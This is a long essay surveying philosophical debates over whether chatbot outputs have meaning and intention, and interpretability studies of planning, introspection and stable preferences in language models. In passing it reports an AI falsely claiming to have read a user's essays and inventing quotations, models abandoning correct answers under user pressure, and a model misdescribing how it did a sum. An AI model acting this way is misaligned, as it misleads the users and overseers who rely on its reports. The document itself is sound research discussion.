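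They then extend the premise to all words. A word is only a sound or a string of marks that could have meant anything. "Boot" can mean the storage space of a car in British English but not in Canadian English, so a speaker has to intend to use one set of conventions. Speakers still can't make words mean whatever they like. Someone in Toronto can't use "boot" for part of a car if they have no reason to expect anyone to understand. But without any intention, nothing connects the marks with one set of conventions rather than another.

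The second premise is that models lack even implicit intentions. As with Luke's use of "Peano", an implicit intention depends on the concept behind the word. Sita has two concepts for "bat", and if her concept of the animal leads her to say the word, that link is her implicit intention. Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that nothing similar happens in a model. If someone asks Sita how to get from Jackson Heights to New York University, she understands the place names, remembers which train goes where and wants to give a sincere answer, whereas a model only predicts one piece of text after another.

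They conclude that a model's outputs have only "ersatz meaning", which readers supply. If an ant crawling through sand happened to leave a trail that looked like "A bat is stuck in the window", a passer-by would automatically read it as a sentence, but would also admit that the trail itself means nothing because an ant made it by accident.

Stone and Stojnić present the dispute as three claims that cannot all be true: chatbots' output is meaningful, output is meaningful only if a communicative intention lies behind it, and chatbots have no communicative intentions. Hattiangadi and Schoubye reject the claim that the output is meaningful. Stone and Stojnić deny that meaning requires an intention, and other philosophers argue that chatbots do have intentions.

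### Saying something by accident

Stone and Stojnić argue that people regularly say meaningful things they did not intend to say. For example, someone who wants to say that cats belong to the family Felidae may say by a slip of the tongue that rats do. "Rats" still means rats, so the sentence is meaningful but false, and it would be marked wrong in a quiz. Similarly, a doctor might accidentally send a nurse a message meant for the doctor's child, "Don't forget the test at 4pm". A nurse who then tests the patient at four can fairly claim to have followed instructions.

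On Stone and Stojnić's account, which word someone utters depends on which entry in their mental dictionary produced it, whatever they intended. The word then has its conventional meaning. When Sita made her mistake about the bat, the entry for the animal produced her word, so this account also makes what she said false, as Hattiangadi and Schoubye judge. Her example therefore doesn't favour either theory, but slips of the tongue favour Stone and Stojnić's.

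Hattiangadi and Schoubye could reply that slips are exceptions that have meaning only because speakers mostly say what they intend. This seems right about language as a whole, since it is hard to see how conventions could arise among speakers who never intended anything. But on this view, a particular utterance can still get its meaning from everyone else's practice, which is what defenders of chatbots claim about chatbot output.

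Words that depend on context are harder for Stone and Stojnić. They hold that "she" refers to the most prominent person who fits the word, and that rules of language determine who is most prominent, partly from how the sentences are connected. In the example of the red glasses, the wearer is probably Sita if the second sentence explains how she could see so far, but probably Maya if it describes what Sita saw. Something has to settle which connection holds, and the speaker's intention is a natural candidate. Stone and Stojnić have defended other answers at length, but they acknowledge that their view is unorthodox.

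However, a chatbot's words usually have a context. Hattiangadi and Schoubye concede that their argument about "tall" assumes the model is not relying on the user's prompt. If a parent asks whether Malik is tall for a five-year-old and the chatbot answers "Yes, he is quite tall", the parent has already supplied the comparison.

Stone and Stojnić's account also doesn't answer Lake and Murphy's objection. Stone and Stojnić accept that people have communicative intentions, which usually succeed, and they don't claim that chatbots have any. A chatbot's sentence could then be meaningful English even though nothing like Levelt's process produced it, and the chatbot would still be a poor model of how people choose words.

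### Do models have implicit intentions?

Hattiangadi and Schoubye support their second premise with claims about how models work, and some of these are wrong or incomplete. Citing Lake and Murphy, they say a model gives "bat" the same vector whether it refers to the animal or the equipment. As with "Muhammad", this is true only of the input vector, and Lake and Murphy's own "bank" test showed the contextual vector changing with the sense. Stone and Stojnić describe how training produces this result for "racket". It pushes the vectors for different occurrences in different directions, some that help predict words like "tennis" and "serve" and others that help predict words like "din" and "banging".

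Each of these vectors leads to different words, so if an implicit intention is only a link from an internal representation to behaviour, a model may well have something like one. Hattiangadi and Schoubye add that any set of vectors can be interpreted in infinitely many ways. This is the reinterpretation problem, which applies to brain states too and would remain however well a model separated the two senses of "bat".

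They also argue that a model loses track of which units have meaning, because it divides text into pieces chosen for efficiency. Stone and Stojnić point out that listeners have a similar problem. "I want a racket" and "I want to rack it" can sound the same, so listeners have to infer where the words begin and end. A model's later layers can likewise combine pieces into words, so the information isn't necessarily lost for good.

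Another argument is that a chatbot usually selects each piece of text partly at random, from candidates that may lead to contradictory answers. Hattiangadi and Schoubye contrast this with Sita, who chooses among different ways of saying the same thing. The contrast is less clear for single words, because in models of human speech "cat" and "bone" also compete with "dog". The argument is stronger for whole answers, because it is hard to maintain that a model is expressing a belief if it gives contradictory answers to the same question on different occasions. But this applies only to questions the model answers inconsistently.

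The argument from training needs the most correction. Hattiangadi and Schoubye write that models learn to predict tokens, or pieces of text, "from start to finish", so any implicit intention they had would be to predict the next token. They describe later training as much the same process on more specialized data, perhaps with human feedback about the correct continuation. This fits the first stage of training and the part of post-training in which models imitate example conversations, but not training by reward, where the reward depends on how good a whole answer is and there is no correct next token.

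Correcting this mistake does not show that models have communicative intentions. Stone and Stojnić describe training by reward accurately and take it as a reason for doubt. A Gricean speaker wants to get a particular message across, whereas training rewards a piece of text, perhaps for reasons unrelated to its message. Suppose a user asks whether the capital of Australia is Canberra or Sydney and adds "I think it's Sydney." A system whose training has favoured agreement might reply "Yes, it's Canberra," including the "yes" because raters like it and not because it helps convey a message.

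Stone and Stojnić add that an intention involves commitment. Someone who has decided to go by train normally stops considering flights, but it is unclear whether a system that picks high-scoring text commits to anything. The scores also reflect what raters liked in general, not whether the current user has understood.

These doubts are reasonable, but they come close to the redescription fallacy, because they infer what is inside a system from what its training rewarded. Natural selection favoured ancestors who left more descendants, yet most human intentions are about other things. It would be more direct to look inside the models, for example to test whether a model settles on something to say before it produces the words.

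### Lent meaning and copied meaning

If a model's outputs are meaningless, something else must explain how people learn from them. Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether any mammals can fly, and it answers that a bat is a mammal and can fly. Hattiangadi and Schoubye say that the reader takes "bat" to mean the animal because only this reading makes the answer relevant and likely to be true. The reader learns something by in effect pretending that a competent speaker wrote the sentence. On this view, unlike a friend's answer, a chatbot's isn't testimony, and Hattiangadi and Schoubye leave open exactly how it can give people knowledge.

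Stone and Stojnić object that this makes it awkward to say what chatbots get wrong. In 2025 the writer Amanda Guinzburg asked ChatGPT to help her choose essays to send to a literary agent. ChatGPT praised the essays, quoted lines she had not written and told her it was reading "every word", although it had not retrieved the text. It is natural to call these replies false, and only something meaningful can be false. Hattiangadi and Schoubye can answer that the replies are false on their most natural interpretation, and that this is enough to justify Guinzburg's complaint. The example shows only that their way of speaking is cumbersome.

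In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, Lederman and Mahowald (2024) develop their comparison with photocopiers into a fuller account of meaning without intentions. They start from the psychologist Alison Gopnik's idea that language models are cultural technologies, like libraries and printing presses, which pass on what people have already written. They distinguish basic meaning, which words have when someone with beliefs and intentions produces them, from derivative meaning, which words get through a causal connection to earlier words. A photocopy has derivative meaning, even if the machine copied the page by accident.

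A language model writes sentences that nobody has written before, so Lederman and Mahowald have to explain how such sentences can have derivative meaning. They first imagine a program that picks single words at random from a collection of text. Each time it copies "Shakespeare", the word refers to the poet. But if it happens to produce "Shakespeare was born in 1564", the sentence as a whole is an accident and means nothing. Then they imagine a program that takes a real sentence and swaps the name for another, producing "Plato was born in 1564". This sentence is new and false, but it has meaning because the program reliably preserves the structure of the original.

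They propose that language models preserve a more general property, intelligibility. A sentence is intelligible in English if someone could understand it by following the conventions of English. A model trained on intelligible text mostly produces more of it, but would produce gibberish if trained on gibberish. On this account, the model's individual words get their meaning from the training text, and its sensitivity to intelligibility lets it combine them into meaningful sentences.

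Besides their argument from English\*, Hattiangadi and Schoubye answer with a dilemma about what understanding a sentence requires. If it requires only that the reader can apply some language's conventions, then the supposed derivative meaning is just ersatz meaning. If the reader's interpretation must also match the producer's, then nobody can understand a model's output, because the model has no interpretation to match.

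Requiring the reader's interpretation to match the producer's is too strict if the producer is the machine, since a photocopier has no interpretation either. The reader of a photocopy can match the original author's interpretation instead. A new sentence from a model has no such author, so the reader can match only the conventions of the people whose text the model learned from. Stone and Stojnić would say this is enough, while Hattiangadi and Schoubye require an intention behind each use.

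### Marion Starlight

Lederman and Mahowald themselves doubt that derivative meaning can explain everything models do. They asked GPT-4 to choose a real historical figure, invent a name for the person and give some facts about them. It wrote about "Marion Starlight", who criticized the French monarchy in a famous pamphlet, played a critical role in the Revolution, was involved in the Committee of Public Safety and was executed. "Marion Starlight" seems to refer to Robespierre, but if nobody in the training text had used the name for him, the model can't have copied the reference. They also describe a task in which a model draws a new picture out of typed characters, names its parts and then uses these names to describe it. The parts did not exist until the model drew them, so nobody could have referred to them before.

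If models have no intentions of their own, the new names might get their reference from the intentions of people involved in other ways. Lederman and Mahowald consider four possibilities:

- The people who gave feedback in post-training could supply the intentions. But Lederman and Mahowald expect that models without this training could do the task well enough too.
- The developers could supply them. A thermometer can report a temperature that nobody has ever thought about, because its maker intended its readings to stand for temperatures. But suppose one team builds a model to measure how probable sentences are, and another team builds the same model as a chatbot. It would be odd if only the chatbot's names referred to anything.
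- The user who wrote the prompt could supply them. But the same prompt might come by chance from a random text generator, and the answer would seem just as meaningful.
- The reader could supply them. Lederman and Mahowald find this the most promising answer, but it seems to make too many things meaningful. If a species of frog evolved to croak only before rain, with a croak that sounded like "rain", people could learn about the weather from it, but the frogs would not be speaking English.

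*Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* argues that the designers' intentions can give a model's outputs meaning and truth-value. Stone and Stojnić accept this for a bank's form letters or a computer-written weather forecast, where designers have worked out which words should express which data. But no designer decided that ChatGPT should use "those pieces" to refer to Guinzburg's essays. Designers might intend whatever the model writes to count as English, but this general intention alone wouldn't determine which meaning of "bat" a sentence uses.

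Pepp (2025), in *Reference without intentions in large language models*, draws on criticisms by Kripke and the philosopher Keith Donnellan of the idea that names refer by description. Hattiangadi and Schoubye group Pepp's view with Lederman and Mahowald's account of derived meaning. *The Semantic Reference of Proper Names* (Devitt, 2025) lists Pepp among several philosophers influenced by Donnellan who reject Kripke's account of a chain back to the first naming. If reference needs no such chain, it might matter less that "Marion Starlight" has no earlier history, but something would still have to connect the new name with Robespierre.

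Stone and Stojnić think the connection comes from the text and the facts it describes. They imagine a friend who plays the same game and gives the same description of "Marion Starlight", but is thinking of another revolutionary, Paul Barras, and has misremembered his life. They judge that the friend's text is still about Robespierre. If so, a new name can refer to someone the speaker did not intend, and GPT-4's use of such a name is not evidence of an intention.

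Not everyone will share this judgement. If the friend explained, "I was thinking of Barras", we might well say that the text was about Barras and got the facts wrong, just as Luke's false message was about Peano. The cases differ because "Peano", unlike "Marion Starlight", had an established use. What the new name refers to therefore depends more on the description, but it isn't obvious that the description overrides what the friend had in mind.

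One could also accept that most of a model's text has derivative meaning but deny that its newly invented names refer to anything. Lederman and Mahowald have some sympathy with this more modest option. Its drawback is that we would have to call apparently meaningful text meaningless in these cases.

### Beliefs and desires as the best explanation

If models have intentions, they could name things as people do, which would explain how they produce new names. Lederman and Mahowald take this explanation as some evidence that models have beliefs, desires and intentions, at least as interpretationists understand them. Interpretationism, associated with the philosophers Daniel Dennett and Donald Davidson, holds that a system has these states if and only if the hypothesis that it has them explains its behaviour well. A good explanation here makes accurate predictions, applies to a wide range of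 situations and is easy to use.

If we know that a friend wants coffee, we can predict that they will buy some, will not want more after several cups and may want coffee again tomorrow. Physics might predict all this more accurately, but nobody could do the calculation. Saying that an apple wants to fall adds nothing, because we have no independent way to tell when it wants to. ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, might fool someone into thinking it has beliefs for an hour, but we can predict its mistakes better by assuming that it follows fixed rules. Interpretationists therefore deny that ELIZA has beliefs.

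Modern models are a better case. If a prompt says that Lu is a professor of French history, a model may go on to write that Lu does research, teaches students and reads French. A complete explanation would involve the model's training text and billions of weights. We can predict much of what it writes far more easily by supposing that it believes what the prompt said about Lu and has general beliefs about professors. Even if the model invents the claim that Lu teaches at Harvard, we can predict in the same way that it will put Lu's office in Cambridge. If its answers about everything were wildly inconsistent, interpretationists would conclude that it had no beliefs.

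This modest conception of belief doesn't require consciousness or much intelligence, and Lederman and Mahowald note that on many philosophical views spiders and fish have beliefs too. Cappelen and Dever go much further in recent work, as Stone and Stojnić describe it. Their "Whole Hog Thesis" is that ChatGPT is a full linguistic and cognitive agent on a par with humans. They start from the observation that it answers questions and makes suggestions, and they think philosophers should be very cautious about dismissing the rich mental states that people attribute to it on this basis. Stone and Stojnić object that Cappelen and Dever don't explain what a communicative intention in ChatGPT would be, given what we know about how it works.

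An interpretationist can reply that an intention consists in a pattern of behaviour and needs no particular mechanism, but the pattern still has to be the right one. Being able to predict that a model will put Lu's office in Cambridge supports attributing to it a belief about Lu, but doesn't show that it wants anyone else to share that belief. Evidence for the kind of intention Grice described would have to come from how a model adapts to its audience, for example by trying another explanation when a user has misunderstood the first.

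Other philosophers look at internal states as well as behaviour. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) split the question of whether models have beliefs, desires and intentions into whether they have internal representations and whether they have dispositions to act. They argue that models satisfy key conditions for representation from several theories, including theories based on information, causes and function. Hattiangadi and Schoubye also define implicit intentions partly by a speaker's internal states. An interpretationist could decide that GPT-4 intended to rename Robespierre without knowing anything about its vectors, but for Hattiangadi and Schoubye the answer depends on what inside the model led it to write the name.

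## Evidence of plans, goals and beliefs behind a model's words

Someone who says "I was hoping for a butter knife" wanted one before speaking, and would have said something else if they had wanted a steak knife. Researchers with access to a language model can look for an inner state that plays a similar part by recording and changing the numbers the model computes. The state should exist before the model produces the word, and changing the state should change the word. The state should also be more than the word's own probability. That probability also comes before the word and helps determine it, so if it were enough, every word a model wrote would count as chosen for a reason.

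Sion (2026), in *Before the Choice*, explains why weaker evidence is not enough. A driver who turns left at a junction may have compared both roads or may just be following a habit, and the turn looks the same either way. Reading information from a model's vectors with a simple classifier, called a probe, is not enough either, because the model may not use what researchers can decode, as with colours and sizes.

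Sion's experiments on whether a model represents the path it does not take show how easily a probe can mislead. In one, a probe that could identify the option the model chose could work out the rejected one by elimination. After Sion removed one such shortcut, the probe was right 52.1% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The difference could easily have been chance, and Sion does not conclude from it that the model ignores the other path.

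### A rhyme chosen before the line

In 2025 Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic studied how the model Claude 3.5 Haiku finishes a couplet that begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Its usual second line was "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) describes two ways a model could write such a line. It could improvise, producing one word at a time and finding a rhyme when it reached the end, or it could plan, choosing "rabbit" first and writing a line that leads there.

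The Anthropic researchers examined the model's features with a tool related to sparse autoencoders. At the line break, before the model had written any of the second line, features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit" instead. They also suppressed the features for both words and added one for "green", which changed the ending only when they did it at the line break. In a random sample of 25 poems, adding a feature for a new rhyme word made the model end its line with that word 70% of the time.

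This is good evidence of a plan. The features were active several words before the rhyme, and changing them changed the rhyme. They weren't just a prediction of the next word, because the next word was "His". The strongest evidence is that the middle of the line also changed to fit the new ending, since "Like a starving" leads naturally to an animal and "a powerful" to a habit.

However, the Anthropic researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, as Jacopin (2026) points out in *Planning or Improvisation?*. Their tools may have missed such features in the other poems, or the model may not always plan. Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) add in *What's the plan?* that the study relies on a few persuasive examples from one model that outsiders cannot inspect.

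The language model started with a word and found a thought to go with it, which reverses the order in Levelt's model of speech, where a speaker finds words for a thought. Poets also work from word to thought, but this kind of planning doesn't show that the language model intended to tell the reader anything about rabbits.

### Which models plan, and how far ahead

Later studies used open models, which anyone can inspect, and some set a stricter standard for planning. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, point out that a probe could easily predict the future output of a program that lists the even numbers, though the program plans nothing. They say a model plans only if its inner representation of a later word causes it both to produce that word (forward planning) and to write something suitable beforehand (backward planning).

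Their simplest test uses sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", which a model should continue with "an accountant". To choose "an" over "a", the model has to take into account a word it hasn't written yet. Among Alibaba's Qwen3 models, the one with 14 billion parameters chose "an" correctly more than 80% of the time, while the smallest models always wrote "a". The larger models had features for "accountant" that were active before they wrote the article. Suppressing these features made the models worse at choosing "an", and strengthening them fivefold corrected many of the failures.

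The "accountant" features seem to raise the probability of "an" through other features that deal with the choice between "a" and "an", rather than directly, as a side effect of how the vectors are arranged. Hanna and Ameisen tested this by strengthening the "accountant" features while holding the model's other features fixed, so that only the direct effect remained. The increase in the probability of "an" mostly disappeared. This is a small piece of planning, but it satisfies all three conditions. It is also closer to ordinary speech than the rhyme is, because the planning starts from the idea of who does the job.

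The same models did less well on couplets. Changing the features for a rhyme at the end of the first line led the larger models to end the second line with the new rhyme about 40% of the time, while they normally rhymed about 60% of the time. But the models did not adapt the earlier words of the second line to the new rhyme. They were just as likely to reach it from the middle of the original line as from the middle of the altered one. Hanna and Ameisen conclude that the models planned the rhyme in advance but did little to shape the words leading up to it.

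Maar and colleagues reach a more generous conclusion from 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They added a vector at the end of a couplet's first line to push the model toward another rhyme. One model then replaced "Soaring above where true joy will sing" with "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". They also gave models the second line alone, without its last word, and asked for an ending. The models supplied the original rhyme sound more often than chance, which suggests that the earlier words already led toward it. The researchers call this kind of planning universal.

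The disagreement is partly about where the change is made. Altering a model's vector for the last word of the first line may only alter its record of which sound it has to match. A poet who misheard "carrot" as "parrot" would also write a different second line, and this wouldn't show when the poet chose the rhyme. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, therefore tested the last word and the line break separately. They copied a model's internal state from a poem with one rhyme into a poem with another:

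| Model | Can a probe read the coming rhyme at the line break? | Does copying the state at the line break change the rhyme? |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | Yes | Yes, up to 63% of the time |
| Qwen3-32B | Yes | Almost never |
| Llama-3.1-70B | Yes | Almost never |

In the Qwen and Llama models, information about the rhyme was present at the line break but had almost no effect there. They kept relying on the last word of the first line while they wrote the second. In Gemma, the influence passed from that word to the line break about halfway through the network, and Ma and Rui traced most of the transfer to five of the model's attention mechanisms. Size alone evidently doesn't explain the difference, since the Llama model is more than twice Gemma's size.

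Jacopin found even less in four small open models, each with at most about 2.6 billion parameters. Adding a feature for a new rhyme word at the line break made that word the first word of the next line in 703 of 720 samples, but didn't change the rhyme. Replacing the whole internal state at the line break changed the rhyme in only 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 when nothing was replaced. Jacopin used different tools from Anthropic's and interprets the results as limiting where the finding applies, not refuting it.

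These results are compatible if some models learn to plan for some tasks. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that models learn to plan piece by piece, starting with cases that are common in text, such as "a" and "an". They also suggest that ordinary pretraining does little to encourage planning. If a model wrongly predicts "a" before "accountant", the training text still supplies the correct "an", so the model never has to continue from its mistake. It does have to when it is trained by reward on its own answers, so that kind of training may encourage more planning. The open models in these experiments are much weaker than the leading models of late 2026, which may not plan as little.

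Instructions can also give a model the word to aim for. In *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks* (2026), researchers asked a model for sentences with a set length and final word, such as a ten-word sentence ending in "telescope". For lengths under 11 words, its sentences were almost always exactly right. The model could hardly do this without some sense of how many words remained. But the final word was given in the prompt, so the task shows that a model can write toward a goal, not that it has goals of its own.

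### Asking a model whether it meant a word

People can usually tell a slip of the tongue from what they meant to say. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2025) tested whether Anthropic's Claude models can make a similar distinction.

Lindsey showed a model a sentence and asked for the word that came to mind, but forced the answer to be an unrelated word, such as "bread". Lindsey then asked whether the model had meant to say it. Models typically said that it was an accident. Lindsey then repeated the conversation, but added a vector for bread to the model's activity while it was reading the sentence, before the forced answer. To make this vector, Lindsey had recorded the model's activity when someone asked it about bread and subtracted its average activity for a hundred other words.

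With the concept planted, the model was more likely to accept "bread" as intended, and it made up a reason why the word had come to mind. Across 50 sentence-word pairs, Claude Opus 4.1 called the forced word an accident significantly less often when Lindsey planted the matching concept in certain layers. The effect was strongest just over halfway through the network. Planting the concept after the forced word had no similar effect. Lindsey also planted random other concepts as a control, to check that the effect depended on the match with the forced word and not just on the interference. So the model's answer depended partly on its own earlier activity, not only on rereading the conversation.

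This is weaker evidence of intention than it first appears. The planted state came before the word but did not produce it, because the experimenter had forced the word. Planting the state changed the model's later verdict. The state may also be nothing more than the probability the model gave the word. Lindsey suggests that the model compares the forced word with its stored predictions of what would come next, and calls these predictions its "intentions" in quotation marks. If that is right, the model can detect that "bread" was not what it was about to write, but it doesn't follow that the model had meant to communicate anything.

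A related experiment has clearer success rates. Lindsey told models that a researcher might inject a "thought" into their activity and asked whether they detected one. At the best setting, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and correctly named the concept about 20% of the time. An answer counted only if the model reported the injection before writing the word for the concept, so it could not have learned of the concept by reading its own output. In 100 trials with nothing injected, none of Anthropic's production models claimed to detect a thought. Models did worse when asked only whether they were experiencing anything unusual. Opus 4.1 said yes 42% of the time with a concept injected and 20% without, but only 2 of its 50 answers with an injection suggested that it had noticed the concept.

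Other researchers have questioned what even the successes show:

- Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, found that large open models can tell that something has happened without being able to tell what. Their wrong guesses tend to be common, concrete words such as "apple".
- In *Feeling the Strength but Not the Source* (2025), the small model Llama 3.1 8B matched the 20% success rate, but the ability collapsed when the researchers changed the format of the question.
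- *Introspection or entropy?* accepts that a model's reports can be accurate and can depend on its inner state, but denies that this amounts to introspection in open models. Someone who discovers that they are angry by looking in a mirror has also made an accurate report. One of its tests is whether injecting a concept makes a model say "yes" more often to unrelated questions too.

Lindsey had checked Opus 4.1 for that last problem and found no increase in "yes" answers to unrelated questions, so the objection may hold for only some models. Lederman and Mahowald's criticism is more serious for the question of meaning, because a speaker who knows only that something odd is going on inside them does not yet know what they intended to say.

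A chatbot's explanation of why it chose a word is also not good evidence by itself. In Anthropic's 2025 work on Claude 3.5 Haiku, the model added 36 and 59 by combining a rough estimate of the total with a separate calculation of its last digit. Asked how it had done the sum, it instead described carrying the one, the method taught in school.

### Do preferences guide choices?

A plan for one line of verse can disappear once the line is finished. A goal should last longer and guide many different choices in the same direction. A chatbot's claim that it prefers honesty or dislikes violence is therefore not enough evidence of a goal. Its statements should also agree with one another and with what it does.

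Some of the clearest evidence comes from preferences that researchers trained into models. Lindsey describes work by Betley and colleagues, who trained models to make risky decisions. When later asked how they decided between two lotteries, the models described themselves as "risk-seeking". Plunkett and colleagues trained GPT-4o and a smaller version of it to choose according to randomly generated weights, so that one feature of an option might count for twice as much as another. The models could then report these weights accurately without having observed their own choices. Since the weights were random, the models couldn't have inferred them from what people generally prefer.

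In these cases, a lasting state guides the model's choices and also affects what it says about them. This roughly meets Lake and Murphy's requirement about goals. But the preferences came from the experimenters, so the result shows that models can have stable preferences of a sort but does not show whether an ordinary chatbot has many.

A critic can also question how a model predicts its own choices. Binder and colleagues found that models trained to predict their own behaviour did so better than other models trained to predict that same behaviour, and took this as a sign of privileged access. Other researchers replied that a model predicts any similar model well, and is most similar to itself. They found no advantage beyond what this similarity explains. Their criticism doesn't directly explain the random weights, but it means that a correct prediction such as "I would choose the safer option"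 can be made without consulting a goal.

To test whether an ordinary chatbot's preferences last, researchers can insert the opposite answer into a conversation as if the model had given it. In Wang, Mahajan and colleagues' *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Claude Opus 4.5 detected between 9% and 35% of inserted answers that went against its preferences, with no false positives. Models also often returned to their usual choice later in the conversation. One would expect this if the preference were a stable feature of the model rather than an accident of one answer. A sceptic will say that a usual choice is by definition a probable one, so a model's return to it shows only that the choice is probable. To distinguish a stable preference from a merely probable answer, researchers would have to find a state of the model that also explains its choices in unfamiliar situations, then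 change that state to see whether the choices change.

The preferences a model expresses can change a lot during a conversation. *Beyond the Sycophancy Score* (2026) tested how far eight recent models give way to users who push for an answer. When the user's mood turned from joy to despair, Claude Sonnet 5's rate of endorsing personal choices fell from 85% to 30% in one turn. When the user had been despairing throughout, the rate at the same point was 72%. This difference is evidence against a settled view of the choices themselves, but it could be evidence for a more general stable aim, such as responding to what a person seems to need, because a sudden collapse in someone's mood is a reason to reconsider a decision.

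### Squirrels, dolphins and unicorns

Lake and Murphy require that words be able to change someone's beliefs about the world. A child who hears that sharks are fish but dolphins are mammals may understand all four words differently afterwards, and may act on the difference years later. Lake and Murphy asked whether a model had any beliefs before asking whether words could change them.

They had BERT and GPT-2 complete sentences about 31 animals, such as "A squirrel is a ___" and "Squirrels are ___". They compared the probabilities the models assigned to four answers: mammal, bird, fish and insect. Random guessing would be right a quarter of the time.

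| Model | Right in the singular | Right in the plural | Singular and plural answers disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 54.8% | 77.4% | 51.6% |
| GPT-2 | 83.9% | 77.4% | 35.5% |

The last column matters most. BERT classed "squirrels" as mammals but "a squirrel" as a bird, and "whales" as mammals but "a whale" as a fish. Its two scores correspond to 17 and 24 of the 31 animals, which requires at least 7 disagreements, but there were 16. A person who is mistaken about whales will usually make the same mistake in both forms of the sentence.

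Small changes of wording had similar effects. After "Sharks are fish but dolphins are", BERT predicted "mammals", but when "and" replaced "but", it predicted "birds". The models were also tested on whether 19 kinds of animal had legs, fins or wings. When the animal's name was singular, BERT's answer was wings for all 19, though none was a bird. GPT-2 once wrote a fluent story in which unicorns had a "distinctive horn" in one sentence and four horns in the next.

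Lake and Murphy concluded that it was unclear whether such models held any "genuine and consistent beliefs" about categories. That was fair, though the method, like the test with dirty bowls, put the models at a disadvantage, because few people would ever write that a squirrel is a mammal. But a difference between "a whale" and "whales" is hard to explain this way, since the same writing habits should affect both.

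Current models are far more consistent, and no one would now expect a leading model to say that a squirrel is a bird. But even the best models did noticeably worse on the elementary exam by Kelly and colleagues when they had to be right every time.

Pressure from a user is a harder test. When the user simply repeated an answer, the eight models in *Beyond the Sycophancy Score* adopted it 15.0% of the time. Bad arguments and emotional appeals worked slightly less often, 12.9% and 13.2% of the time. In 84% of the cases where a model ended with the user's answer, it had switched right after the first push, so a model that resisted once usually went on resisting.

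How much we can infer about a model's beliefs from this depends on what the model could do without the pressure. The researchers distinguish cases in which a model usually solves the problem but still gives way from cases in which it usually can't solve the problem and defers to the user. It is reasonable to defer when one has no idea, but not to give up a correct answer because someone has repeated a wrong one. Giving up a correct answer in this way suggests that the model either didn't hold it firmly or was trying harder to express something else. People also give way in arguments without changing their minds, so we can't tell from the words alone which of these has happened.

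### Three ways to take in a new fact

Lake and Murphy doubted that anyone could correct GPT-2 by telling it that unicorns have only one horn, since one sentence would have a trivial effect on its representations. This is true of the model's weights, the numbers adjusted during training. But a sentence in a conversation changes the contextual vectors, so the model can use the information immediately without any change to its weights. In the study by Zimmerman and colleagues, models that followed written rules for fictional languages took in many new facts this way. Unless another program saves a fact and supplies it again, however, the model starts the next conversation without it, whereas the child still knows about dolphins years later.

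Researchers can also directly change what a model represents, which Lake and Murphy could not see how to do. Anthropic's researchers gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the prompt "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it answered "Austin". Features for Texas were active between "Dallas" and the answer. When the researchers replaced them with features for California, the model answered "Sacramento".

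This fits the three conditions well. "Texas" was not the word the model was about to write, yet it came before the answer, and changing it changed the answer in a sensible way. This is some of the best evidence that a model's words can depend on something like a belief about where a city is. But the edit applied only to that one piece of text, and the model went on placing Dallas in Texas afterwards. A lasting edit would also have to meet a tougher standard, because someone who came to believe that Dallas was in California would revise their ideas about its governor, its time zone and the drive to Los Angeles. An edit that changed only the answer about the capital would not have changed a belief.

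Further training changes a model's weights. Lake and Murphy accepted that a model that predicted "fish" for dolphins would learn to predict "mammals" after seeing the correct sentence enough times, but they asked whether this would also change its predictions in other sentences about dolphins.

Betley and colleagues offer a partial answer. They trained models on risky decisions, and the models could afterwards describe themselves as risk-seeking, so what they learned carried over to a quite different kind of sentence. But the lesson was about the models' own behaviour and required further training, whereas a person needs to hear about dolphins only once. Current models can learn this quickly within a conversation and can retain what they learn through training, but Lake and Murphy's child learns quickly and retains the lesson from a single sentence.

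### Whose goals are they?

A sceptic could accept all these results and still deny that a model has goals or beliefs of its own. On this view, a language model plays characters. It has learned from many people's writing and can continue a text in the voice of a pirate, a physicist or a frightened child. Post-training makes it play a helpful assistant most of the time. When the assistant says it hopes to help, the hope belongs to the character, as the wish to ruin Othello belongs to Iago and not to the actor.

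Some of the evidence fits this picture. Lindsey describes Claude as producing the words of an "Assistant character", and suggests that models may have learned to report inner states because this helps them predict what characters will say about themselves. Models without post-training reported detecting an injected concept no more often when there was one than when there was none. Macar, Yang and colleagues, in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, found that detection is strongest when a model is writing as the assistant. Lindsey leaves open how far models tie their inner states to the assistant rather than to the user or anyone else in the conversation.

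The role-play view still allows for inner states that control a model's words. An actor playing Iago has to remember the plot and know which line comes next, and the "rabbit" features controlled Claude's verse whether the poet was Claude or a character. But the view challenges the inference from such states to a goal that the model itself has. To test this inference, researchers could ask a model to write as people with very different aims and see whether any preference persists across all the roles. A preference that disappeared as soon as the model stopped writing as the assistant would belong to the character.

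It is less clear that this would matter to someone talking to the assistant, since the character's preferences would still explain and predict its words. For an interpretationist, that may be all there is to having a goal. Lake and Murphy asked for "genuine" desires, and the comparison with acting gives that word a clear sense for people, because an actor has desires of their own offstage. A model has no obvious equivalent of being offstage. Everything it writes is in some voice, so if its characters' goals don't count, there may be no others.

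## The instruction objection: from understanding a request to carrying it out

A speaker with a goal often needs a listener who can act on it. When someone at the table says "Pick up the knife", the listener has to find the knife among the other cutlery, know that the handle is for holding and the blade for cutting, and use this knowledge to reach for the knife, grip it and lift it. If the speaker adds "carefully", the listener has to move differently, and a listener who knows that blades can cut fingers can work out how without being told.

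The text-trained models that Lake and Murphy examined could respond to such a request only with more text. Lake and Murphy don't count this as a fault, since the models weren't built to act. They argue that attaching a robot body to a language model and teaching it some instructions would not be enough. The vector for "knife" would need enough structured information for the robot to pick up the knife and not the spoon. The system would also have to reuse that information in new sentences, such as "point the knife", even if its training had included the word only in phrases like "put down the knife". BERT's nearest neighbours for "knife" include "dagger", "blade" and "slicing". The vector evidently reflects something about a knife's parts and uses, but such a list doesn't show whether a motor system could use the vector to find the handle.

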